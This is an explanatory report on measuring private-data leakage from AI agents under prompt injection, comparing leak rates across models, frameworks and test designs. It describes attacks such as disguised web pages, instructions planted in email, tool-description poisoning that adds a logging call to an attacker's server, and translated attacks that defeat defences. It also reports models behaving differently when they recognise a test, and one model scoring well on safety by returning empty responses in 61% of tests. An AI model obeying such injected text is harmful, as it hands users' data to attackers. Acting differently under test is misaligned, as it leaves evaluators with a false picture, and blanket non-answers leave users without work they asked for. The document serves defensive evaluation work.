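The page's wording mattered more. When a page called the secret a credential, the model never sent it. Rahman and Kim also took one successful page and changed only the name of the field meant to hold the secret and the short reason for including it. The attack worked in all 10 trials with the original name, none of 20 with credential names, and 10 of 40 with neutral technical names. Yet the 13 pages they wrote from scratch, with credential names, neutral names and similar labels, failed in all 130 trials. They had expected some of these to work and conclude that they have no rule for predicting which pages will. An attacker who already has a working page can adapt it with little effort, so a tester should include variations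 on known successful attacks as well as new ones.

### Three sources of variation

A leak rate from such a test varies for three reasons, and the usual error bars cover only one of them.

Wording causes the most variation. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each of their two most successful pages and ran each paraphrase ten times on GPT-4o. For one page, the paraphrases' leak rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. The other page had worked every time in its original wording, but its paraphrases had a highest leak rate of 70% and a mean of 14%, so the other four must have failed every time.

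Repeat runs of the same test also give different results. An identical set-up produced 64 leaks in 160 trials on one occasion and 51 on another. Rahman and Kim call this a swing of about 13 points, but it is 13 trials, or 8 percentage points. Using 13 points as a margin of error would mean dismissing some differences that are too large to ignore.

The third source is trial sampling, the chance variation from running only 20 trials of something that happens, say, 40% of the time. It probably doesn't explain the difference between the two runs, because most of the pages leaked either always or never, and those pages add no random variation. If every page had kept its leak rate from the first of these runs, the two totals would usually have differed by no more than about five. Something else may have changed, perhaps the hosted model itself. Evertz and colleagues tested only open models partly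 because companies regularly update the models they host.

These results suggest dividing a limited number of trials among many wordings instead of repeating a few wordings many times. If wordings in general vary as much as the first five paraphrases did, 200 trials divided among five wordings would estimate the average leak rate with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Dividing them among 40 wordings would reduce the error to about 7 points.

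### The effort curve

An attacker succeeds if any one of the wordings they try works. Rahman and Kim therefore calculated the chance that at least one of several randomly chosen paraphrases would succeed. For the page with the mean of 52%, the chance rose to 82% with two paraphrases, 96% with three and 100% with four.

If each try independently had a 52% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − 0.48<sup>*k*</sup>, or 77% for two tries and 89% for three. The published figures are higher, which differences in success rate between the five paraphrases could explain. Rates of 0%, 0%, 60%, 100% and 100% reproduce the mean, the standard deviation and every point on the curve.

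There are ten ways to choose two of these five paraphrases. One choice contains both useless paraphrases and always fails. Two pair a useless paraphrase with the 60% one and fail 40% of the time. The other seven include a paraphrase that always works. The average chance of failure is therefore (1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 10 = 18%, so the chance of success is 82%. With three paraphrases, only one of the ten choices can fail, and it fails 40% of the time, so the chance of success rises to 96%.

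The independent formula would be correct if the attacker might pick the same paraphrase twice. An attacker who discards each failure does better, because the remaining paraphrases are better on average. After one useless paraphrase, the other four have a mean rate of 65%. Sending the same page repeatedly is much less effective, since a useless page stays useless:

| Tries | New paraphrase each time | Independent estimate | Same paraphrase each time |
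|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 57% |
| 3 | 96% | 89% | 59% |

The chance of success is higher than the independent estimate only because there were just five paraphrases. If an attacker had thousands to choose from with the same mean, discarding one would hardly change the average of the rest, and the chance of success after three tries would be close to 89%. The 96% figure also applies only to paraphrases of a page that already worked. An attacker starting from nothing might need many more tries, as the 13 failed pages suggest.

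*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the effects of both repetition and adaptation in attacks on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached 98.5% after only five attempts. The much lower rate after 25 suggests that the tasks differed a great deal. For example, four may have succeeded eventually and one never. Testers should therefore report each task separately, especially since a stolen database does much more harm than an unwanted email.

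Adapting the attack to the model made a larger difference. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of trials, and the strongest new one, which CAISI developed with the UK AI Security Institute, succeeded in 81%. The team tested its attacks on different user tasks from the ones it used to develop them, so the 81% isn't just a result of overfitting to those tasks.

Real attackers may also put in far more work than one research team. In a public competition whose data CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. A test with five wordings is weak evidence of what that many people would find.

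### What zero leaks can show

A test with no leaks doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. Rahman and Kim report their rates with the Wilson interval, a standard way of calculating the range of true rates that fit a result. For a measured rate *p* in *n* trials, its upper limit is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no leaks, *p* is zero. The square root becomes *z*/2*n*, so the top line is *z*²/2*n* + *z*²/2*n* = *z*²/*n*. Multiplying the top and bottom by *n* leaves

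*z*² / (*n* + *z*²).

Since *z*² is about 3.84, the upper limit on the leak rate after no leaks in 20 trials is 3.84/23.84, or 16%. An application that leaks in 5% of attacks would show no leaks in 20 trials more than a third of the time.

| Result | Highest true rate it is compatible with |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20, one class of attack on GPT-4o | 16% |
| 0 of 48, rewritten attacks on the ChatGPT product | 7.4% |
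| 0 of 120, Lan and colleagues' control runs | 3.1% |
| 0 of 200, all ten classes on GPT-4o | 1.9% |
| 0 of 381 | 1.0% |

The same caution applies to a perfect attack. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 trials for the last row, rather than 381. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 trials is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The Wilson limit requires 381 because a 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Either number is a reasonable target, provided the tester chooses it beforehand. For a rate of 0.1%, both are about ten times as large.

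Showing that one version of an application is safer than another takes more trials than ruling out a high failure rate. Kaur calculates how strongly a series of trials without failures favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. It takes 138 such trials to double the odds of the lower rate against the higher one, and 458 to multiply them by ten.

All these calculations assume independent trials, but repeated trials of one page aren't independent evidence about other pages. GPT-4o's 200 safe trials used only ten classes of attack. They put an upper limit of 1.9% on the average leak rate for those pages. The tester has only ten observations for estimating how many other classes might work, so that upper limit is 3.84/13.84, or 28%. Even this assumes that the ten classes were a random sample of what attackers might try, which they weren't.

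A few trials with a good attack can provide stronger evidence than thousands with a weak one. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. To get equally strong evidence from a fixed list of prompts that rarely work, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts. An attack that succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence, however high its success rate. For the support assistant, it would be sensible to try each attack first on a version known to leak and on one with no access to the customer's record. If the measured leak rates are similar, either the attack or the definition of a leak needs to be revised.

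### The secret-key game

Rahman and Kim put the secret directly in the context. Evertz and colleagues also tested secrets that the model had to look up with a tool, which gives some idea of how much difference the tools make. Their paper first appeared in February 2024 and has since changed considerably. The conference version, *Whispers in the Machine* (2026), covers ten agents, 20 tool scenarios and 14 types of attack, and concludes that every agent is vulnerable to at least one attack. The detailed results below come from an earlier version, which tested six open models that are now old, including Llama 3.1.

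In the basic game, the model's instructions contain the four-digit key and an order to keep it secret. The attacker sends one message and wins if the key can be extracted from the reply. Evertz and colleagues wrote 2,000 sets of instructions and ran 100 trials of each type of attack on two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average, the attacks succeeded in 14.6% of trials on the smaller model and 22.4% on the larger one. Success rates varied widely around these averages. For example, an attack that imitated the markers separating the parts of a conversation succeeded in 3% of trials on the smaller model and 82% on the larger one.

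The researchers then moved the key into one of four simulated tools: email, notes, a calendar or cloud storage. In four scenarios, the attacker controlled the user's message and asked for the key. In the others, the attacker also planted an instruction in one tool's data to make the model fetch the key from another. For models trained to use tools, the average leak rates were as follows:

| Model | Baseline | Direct request, key in a tool | Planted instruction, key in another tool |
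|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 50% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 39% | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 1% | 30% | 2% |

Every model leaked more often than its baseline when the attacker asked directly. The planted instruction made much less difference, and with it the largest Llama model leaked less often than its baseline. The planted instruction only worked if the model used two tools correctly, so some attacks may have failed because the model made a mistake, not because it resisted.

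The conference version says that the tools themselves can increase leakage. The experiment supports this for attacks, but it doesn't show that tools cause leaks when nobody is attacking, because every trial with a tool involved a request for the key. The harmless questions, such as whether the model likes pineapple on pizza, appeared only in the basic game without tools, and none produced a leak in 100 trials on either model. A test of tools without an attack would give the model harmless tasks that require the tool holding the key.

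Evertz and colleagues also connected the two Llama 3.1 models to real Gmail and Google Drive accounts. The user asked for a summary of an email, which contained an instruction to find a key in Drive and email it to the attacker. Both models did so in 99 of 100 trials. Telling the models not to share confidential data reduced the rate to 34% for the smaller model and 21% for the larger one. Disguising the attack, for example by translating it into another language, raised the rates back to 97% and 94%. Without the disguised attacks, the test would have made the defence look fairly good.

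### Signs of a bad test

A leak rate measured with one fixed wording is hard to interpret, even after hundreds of trials. More trials make the estimate for that wording more precise, but they don't show how a small change to the text would affect it. One of Rahman and Kim's pages worked every time, while four of its five paraphrases never did, so a tester who tried only one wording could have reported either 100% or 0% for the same idea.

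When a table gives leak rates for attacks but none for a clean run, the reader can't tell how much of the leakage the attacks caused. If the application overshares in normal use, the developer may spend months on defences against injection and barely reduce the leak rate.

Planting a secret that the task needs to send somewhere is a harder mistake to spot. Suppose a tester plants an account number and asks the support assistant to log a dispute with an outside payment company, which needs that number. If any message outside the company that contains the number counts as a leak, then doing the task correctly counts as a leak. The attack success rate will be close to 100% without clean runs, but 0% with clean runs and the matched rule, because every clean run also counts as a leak and so no pair can count as a success. The second result is worse, since it would stay at 0% even if the attacker's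 server also received the number every time.

The tester can avoid this by defining a leak as a particular item reaching a particular recipient, as in Hu and colleagues' table of facts and tools. The payment company may receive the account number but the page's author may not, and neither should receive the note about the dispute. Rahman and Kim left for later work the cases where a secret may go to one host but not another.

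## Comparing model providers

A developer with a sound test can run it on several models and choose the one that leaks least. Published comparisons can't always replace this work because their rankings may not hold for other prompts and applications. Some large differences hold up when researchers repeat a test, but many rankings change with the wording of the attack.

### Five models and two channels

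In March 2026, Huang and colleagues compared five models in their tool experiment. Each of 30 extraction queries selected two of five private records, and they ran the series with five random seeds for each model and channel. The test measures data leakage, not just whether a model obeys an attacker.

The last column gives the average number of records the attacker had recovered by the end of a series, first through arguments and then through results.

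| Model | Arguments, any leak | Arguments, complete leak | Results, any leak | Results, complete leak | Records recovered, of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.0% | 26.0% | 36.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 and 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 37.3% | 36.7% | 4.4 and 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.7% | 30.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 4.4 and 4.6 |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 5.0 and 5.0 |
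| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 48.7% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 and 5.0 |

For most of these models, a trial that leaked one record nearly always leaked both. GPT-4o was the exception on the argument channel. It leaked both records in 49% of trials and exactly one in another 51%, so about 74% of the selected records leaked. A developer who looked only at the complete-leak rate would think GPT-4o twice as safe as DeepSeek, although it leaked at least one record in 149 of 150 trials.

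Huang and colleagues describe the version of their test without a model as the upper bound for each channel. Their tables contain no rates for it, but the rates can be inferred from the main results. DeepSeek leaked both records in every trial through arguments, and GPT-4o did the same through results. An upper bound can't be lower than a rate a model reached, so it must be 100% for both rates on both channels. MiniMax-M2.5's any-leak rate on the argument channel was 72 percentage points below this bound.

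### What a lower rate is worth

That reduction protected the five records less than it appears to. With MiniMax-M2.5, an attacker who sent all 30 queries still recovered an average of 4.2 of the five records through arguments, and all five through echoed results.

A simple calculation shows why. MiniMax-M2.5 leaked 27% of the records selected on the argument channel. If each query draws two of the five records at random, a particular record has a 40% chance of selection and so a 0.4 × 0.27 = 10.8% chance of leaking. After *q* queries, the expected number of records recovered is

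5 × (1 − 0.892<sup>*q*</sup>).

The leak reaches 4.2 after 16 queries. A model that leaked everything would pass that point after four. With the lower leak rate, the attacker has to send about four times as many queries, which might take a few more minutes.

The formula predicts 4.8 records after 30 queries, somewhat more than the attacker got. The queries may have drawn on some records more than others, or the same queries may have failed in every series.

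Suppose the company opened the support assistant to the public and had to choose between two models with these rates. The choice would matter a good deal if staff took over after a customer's first three or four messages, but much less if the customer could keep sending messages all afternoon.

### How well the ranking holds

Two models leaked in nearly every trial, and the other three leaked in about a third. The order among those three means little. MiniMax-M2.5 leaked through arguments in 42 of 150 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of 21% to 36%, and the other two models' rates fall within that range.

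A single leak rate doesn't describe Qwen3.5-Plus well. It averaged 30.7% on the argument channel, but the standard deviation between the five series was 35 percentage points. Series with 30, 6, 4, 3 and 3 leaks out of 30 trials, for example, would produce both figures. In that case, the model leaked in every trial of one series and in about 13% of trials across the other four.

In a separate test of retrieval settings, which included the main experiment's two records per query, Qwen3.5-Plus leaked in every trial. Its any-leak rate for echoed results also differs widely between parts of the study:

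- 2.7% in a test of the attack's components, using the full attack;
- 40% in the main experiment;
- 100% in a check on the number of queries, whether the attacker sent 10, 20, 30 or 50.

Huang and colleagues say they can't remove some variation caused by provider updates and formatting differences. Either could be responsible here, or the prompts may have differed between tests. Whatever the cause, a developer can't use these figures to decide whether Qwen3.5-Plus is safer than MiniMax-M2.5 or as leaky as DeepSeek.

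The larger gap is more reliable because it recurred in both of the study's tests of the tool's retrieval settings. Under the standard settings, DeepSeek and GPT-4o again leaked in every trial, while the two MiniMax models leaked in 22% to 32%.

Even this gap depends on the prompts. The researchers also tried three of the models with simpler requests for the data:

| Model | Arguments, main prompts | Arguments, simple prompts | Results, main prompts | Results, simple prompts |
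|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 26.7% | 18.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.7% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 26.0% |

With the simple prompts, GPT-4o still leaked most, but its rate for echoed results fell from 100% to 26%, which is lower than MiniMax-M2.7's rate with the main prompts. A study that tested GPT-4o with the simple prompts and MiniMax-M2.7 with the main ones would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o leaked echoed results less often.

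Which channel leaks more also depends on the prompts. Huang and colleagues report that echoed results generally leaked more than arguments, except in models already near 100%. With the simple prompts, however, arguments leaked much more for all three models. The study therefore gives no general reason to protect one channel before the other.

No single prompt worked best on every model. The full attack specifies which private data to find and where it should appear, and includes a policy for varying the queries. Against Qwen3.5-Plus, echoed results leaked data in 15.3% of trials when the prompt specified only where the data should appear, compared with 2.7% for the full attack. In the same test, MiniMax-M2.7 leaked most with the control prompts.

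All five models are now old. The study names one only as "DeepSeek", without a version number, so nobody repeating that part of the comparison could be sure of using the same model.

### Six models and two sets of web pages

Rahman and Kim compared six models against an attacker who controls only a web page, whereas the attacker in Huang and colleagues' experiment types the query. They tested the models on their ten classes of openly worded attack, then on the seven disguised pages and the plain page those were based on. Their measure also concerns data leaving the application.

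| Model | Openly worded attacks | Family with disguised pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Mistral has the worst score on the open attacks (first column) and the best on the disguised pages (second column). The disguised pages raised the leak rate of each of the other five models by at least 40 points. A model's score on the open attacks hardly predicted the size of this rise, although six models are too few to establish much. Rahman and Kim treat Mistral as an anomaly and don't claim to explain it.

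Some of these averages also depend on very few pages. GPT-4o mini's 10% comes from one class of attack, which worked in all 20 trials, while the other nine classes never worked. In the second set of tests, the plain page of that class never worked on GPT-4o mini.

The individual pages show how differently two models from one company can behave. Both models had 20 trials with each page:

| Page | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
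|---|---|---|
| Plain, with no disguise | 0% | 0% |
| Secret as a required value, version 1 | 0% | 85% |
| Version 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Version 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Version 4 | 10% | 65% |
| Version 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Server that looks trusted, version 1 | 40% | 100% |
| Version 2 | 70% | 100% |

Overall, GPT-4o mini leaked in 100 of 160 trials and GPT-4o in 64 of 160, a difference of 22.5 percentage points. If every trial were independent, the standard error of this difference would be 5.4 points. The difference would be more than four times its standard error, which would be strong evidence that the two models leak at different rates.

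But repeated trials of one page aren't independent, so it's better to take the difference for each page and see how much the eight differences vary. They range from 85 points in GPT-4o's favour to 100 points against it, with a standard deviation of 58. Dividing by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 20 points, only slightly smaller than the gap itself. Eight pages aren't enough to show that GPT-4o would leak less often on other disguised pages.

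The models are equally vulnerable to an attacker who can try all eight pages, because at least one page works every time against each model. For such an attacker, the success rate of the best page against each model is more relevant than the average.

The test set-up can matter as much as the model. Rahman and Kim ran a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 that wrote each action in a simple text format, and it leaked in 62.5% of trials with the disguised family. In a later experiment, they ran an uncompressed copy with the model's own chat format, and it leaked in 21.2%. This 41-point difference is larger than the gap between most of the models in the table. The researchers therefore compare results only within one set-up, which is also a sound precaution for readers who want to combine figures from several papers.

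### A tool that records the conversation

In *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker operates a tool server that the user has already connected to the agent, along with an honest server that the task needs. The attacker changes the description of one tool so that the agent, after its last legitimate call, also calls a logging tool on the attacker's server. The attacker wants the arguments of this extra call to contain the user's request, the honest server's name and response, and the agent's answer.

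The researchers tested four models with five honest servers, for software projects (GitHub), maps (Mapbox), payments (PayPal), market data (YFinance) and browser control (Playwright). They used 555 tasks in total and averaged the results over five sampled wordings of the malicious description. They also ran every task with a clean description to check whether the agent could still do its work.

Their attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent made the logging call at the right point. By itself, this would measure only whether the agent followed the injected instruction. They also checked how many of the four fields in each successful call were correct. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of the share of the wanted data that reached the attacker, shown here in brackets:

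| Model | GitHub | Mapbox | PayPal | YFinance | Playwright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% (59%) | 77.1% (67%) | 86.0% (76%) | 84.0% (69%) | 78.7% (66%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% (86%) | 99.9% (76%) | 96.2% (76%) | 99.5% (78%) | 100% (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 100% (94%) | 100% (96%) | 100% (95%) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% (80%) | 86.6% (69%) | 95.2% (86%) | 89.6% (80%) | 93.5% (85%) |

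Claude Sonnet 4 made the logging call more often than GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, with every server, but GPT-OSS-120B leaked more of the data with PayPal, YFinance and Playwright because it copied the fields more accurately. With PayPal, GPT-4o made the call 10 points less often than Claude Sonnet 4 but leaked the same share of the data. The model that follows the instruction to log most often therefore may not be the one that leaks the most data.

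GPT-5's attack success rate was zero with YFinance and Playwright because it wrote tool calls in an invalid format. It also completed none of the ordinary tasks with them, even when the descriptions were clean. Whenever its tools worked, it made the logging call, so averaging its five attack success rates would overstate its resistance. The average would be 60%, the lowest in the table.

The attack also lowered GPT-5's task completion rate, from 72% to 51% with GitHub and from 51% to 33% with Mapbox, which a user might notice. For most other combinations of model and server, the rate changed by less than two percentage points, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

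The choice of attack affected GPT-4o far more than Claude Sonnet 4. With GitHub, two attacks adapted from earlier research worked on GPT-4o in only 4% of runs. A plain instruction to call the logging tool after the task worked in 38%, and the researchers' fuller instruction, which added when to make the call, why it was necessary and that it was compulsory, worked in 63%. Claude Sonnet 4 made the call in more than 99% of runs with either instruction. The gap between the two models was therefore 61 points with the plain instruction and 37 points with the fuller one.

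The attack also worked in two commercial applications, the code editor Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the behaviour wasn't confined to the researchers' own software. These demonstrations included too few runs to estimate how often the attack works.

### Models in use in late 2026

The most useful recent comparison is *FrontierBreach*, in which the security company PromptArmor tested 22 models. PromptArmor took office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks based on ones it had found in real products. All the models ran at medium effort, a setting that limits how much they reason.

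| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

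These rates measure how often attacks achieve their goal, which may be stealing data, installing ransomware or changing a system without permission. An attack doesn't succeed just because the model follows an injected instruction; it must also have its intended effect. Because the rates include goals other than data theft, they aren't leak rates, and a model with a low overall rate could still be relatively weak against data theft.

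The intervals for neighbouring models at the top of the list overlap, so their order is uncertain, but the data support a difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 210, which would make Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% five successful attacks. If some of the 210 runs repeat the same scenario, the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate, for the same reason as with Rahman and Kim's pages.

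The results are a poor guide to choosing a provider, because one model's score is little help in predicting how the provider's next model will do. Two versions of xAI's Grok differ by 58 points, and the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is less than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Newer versions aren't always better either, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did considerably worse than Kimi K3. The list also includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 but not their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

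Providers publish their own figures in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Those for Anthropic's models give an idea of how much the setting matters:

- VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. With safeguards, it was 57.1%.
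- For coding tasks with attacks that adapt to the model, Digital Applied (2026) cites success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.
- Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents, although it had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection run by the security company Gray Swan.

These figures measure whether injected attacks succeed, and none measures the loss of private data separately. The 0.41% for Fable 5 and the 10.0% for Fable 5.2 don't show that the newer model is worse, because the first figure comes from coding and the second from long office tasks, with different attacks. The prompt injection section of the Fable 5.2 system card, which is section 5.2 according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), would be the better source for comparing versions within Anthropic's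 own tests.

Models with low attack success rates on fixed tests have still been hijacked when many people attacked them at once. In the public competition that Gray Swan organised, whose data CAISI helped to analyse, participants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. Every model followed a concealed instruction at least once over the full competition, which had more than 272,000 attempts according to Gray Swan. The competition covered any kind of hijacking, so it doesn't show how much private data each model would have leaked.

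### What a low score can hide

Some models score well on safety because they often return nothing. Reco, another security vendor, gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response in 61% of tests and Opus 4.8 in only 1%. Opus 4.8 usually pointed out the injected instruction and declined to follow it. Both outcomes protect the data, but an employee who asked the support assistant for a summary and got an empty response would have to do the work some other way, perhaps by pasting the customer's record into a less secure tool.

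The model that answers may also differ from the one the tester requested, because safeguards on the Fable models can pass a request to a fallback model. In Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback, according to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). A tester who recorded only the name "Fable 5.1" would have attributed the leaks to the wrong model, although the user would still have lost the data. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a result for one may not apply to the other.

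Another possible source of error is that a model may recognise a test and behave more carefully than in normal use. In its automated audits of general behaviour, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found strong evidence of this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the models' behaviour changed as a result.

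The audits didn't test for leaks, so their percentages can't be used to correct a leak rate. But they suggest that testing with a made-up secret in an obviously artificial task might understate leaks more for some models than for others. Using realistic customer records and ordinary web pages would reduce this problem.

### Running a fair comparison

To choose between two models for the support assistant, the company should run both in its own application with the same system prompt, tools and record, because Llama 3.1's two scores show how much a change of software can affect the result. Each model should still use the tool format its provider recommends. Before any attacks, the tester should run ordinary tasks to confirm that both models can fetch a page, post to the ticketing system and write a summary. This check would have exposed GPT-5's invalid calls immediately.

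The attacks need to vary too. One approach is to give both models the same large set of pages and compare them page by page. The number of pages needed depends on how much the difference between the models varies from page to page. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, that difference had a standard deviation of 58 points. With that much variation, a test would need about 50 pages for an 80% chance of confirming a true gap of 22.5 points, and about 260 pages for a gap of 10 points. A few trials per page are enough.

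Testing two models on the same attack pages can be unfair if the tester developed the pages against only one of them, because pages that worked on that model are more likely to be kept. The tester can avoid this by spending the same effort attacking each model separately, for example the same number of hours or automated attempts, and then running every page on both. The tester can report the average result over all pages and the result of the most effective page against each model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a related method from a study of 14 models, in which the attacks adapt and the tester isolates one variable at a time.

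Hosted models can change during a test. If the tester finishes one model on Monday and starts the other on Thursday, an update in between could look like a difference between the two. It is better to alternate between them, page by page. The log for each run should include:

- the full version name, the date and the effort setting;
- the model that actually answered, if the provider reports it;
- whether the provider's safeguards were on;
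- every tool call, and the text that reached each recorder;
- whether the assistant completed the employee's task.

From these logs the company can calculate how often each model followed the injected instruction, how often any private item reached the page's author, and how many of the record's four items arrived. For example, one model might post something in 10% of runs but include only the dispute note, while the other posts in 6% of runs and always includes the account number. The second model would probably do customers more harm, even though it follows the attacker's instructions less often.

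## How deployment conditions change the result

A model's leak rate depends on the application around it. Llama 3.1's rate fell by two thirds when Rahman and Kim ran it in a different set-up. Other conditions can matter just as much, such as the product's safeguards, the amount of private data in the context, or whether the user has to approve a tool call. A tester can measure each effect by changing one condition at a time.

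### ChatGPT and the model behind it

Rahman and Kim tested GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which gives developers the model without the ChatGPT product. They then tried some of the same disguised pages on ChatGPT itself. They put a made-up secret in the conversation, published the pages on the web and asked ChatGPT to summarize them. They counted a trial as a leak if the reply contained the secret.

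| Page | Leaks, GPT-4o through the API | Leaks, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Secret as a required value, version 3 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Server that looks trusted, version 2 | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Secret as a required value, version 5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 8, together with the next page |
| New page about "account recovery" | Not tested | See above |

Chance can't explain a drop from 20 leaks in 20 trials to none. Rahman and Kim give five possible explanations, which they had no way to separate:

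- ChatGPT may have been running a different model.
- Its browsing tool may have removed the instruction from the page.
- A separate classifier may have detected the injection.
- ChatGPT's system prompt may have been stricter.
- A secret in a reply may be easier to block than one in a tool call.

ChatGPT summarized the disguised pages and ignored the instruction. It refused on the account recovery page, replying that the page contained only a placeholder. Rahman and Kim interpret this as a sign that a classifier screened the input, but the model could have written the same refusal without one.

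The agent in the API test had a tool for posting data. The ChatGPT test used no connector, which is a link to an outside service such as email or cloud storage, and it counted only secrets in the reply, which the attacker who wrote the page can't see. The ChatGPT test therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would send a secret to the attacker through a connector or a web request.

The owner of an application can test these explanations separately by adding one part of the application at a time. For the support assistant, the company could run the same pages on the bare model, then add its system prompt, then any software that cleans the page, then an injection classifier, keeping the tools and the definition of a leak the same throughout. An outsider has fewer options but could recount the leaks in the API trials using only the replies. If that leak rate were also nearly zero, the choice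 of channel would explain most of the gap.

### The framework and its tools

Many agents run inside a framework, ready-made software that supplies the standing instructions, the tools and the loop that executes tool calls. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested eight models in four frameworks on 936 office tasks with no attacker. In one task, a recruiter asked the agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent included a background check that the manager should not have seen. A task counted as a leak if at least one protected fact reached an outside recipient who had no right to it. Four of the models ran in two frameworks each:

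| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | OpenAI Agents SDK | Google ADK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% | 43.6% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 36.9% | 45.0% | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 88.4% | – | 92.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | – | – | 88.1% | 87.3% |

The choice of framework can change which of the two best models leaks less. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked less than GPT-6 Astra did in either of its frameworks. But in OpenClaw, the only framework tested with both models, Claude Opus 5 leaked more. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 leaked at very high rates that varied little between frameworks.

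The 936 tasks come from only 212 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 936 independent tasks would. Even if they counted as only 212 independent tasks, Claude Opus 5's 11-point gap would probably not be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's 8-point gap is less certain.

The rates are much higher than they would be in an ordinary office, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage unnecessary detail and kept only those on which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked in OpenClaw. This selection may have raised OpenClaw's rates in particular, although GPT-6 Astra still leaked less in OpenClaw. The study compared whole frameworks, so the results don't show which part of a framework affects leakage.

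The kind of private data affected the leak rate more than the framework did. Across all the agents, personal preferences leaked in 84.7% of cases and credit card details in 17.1%. A tester who planted only an account number in the support assistant's record could therefore miss most leaks of the note about the dispute.

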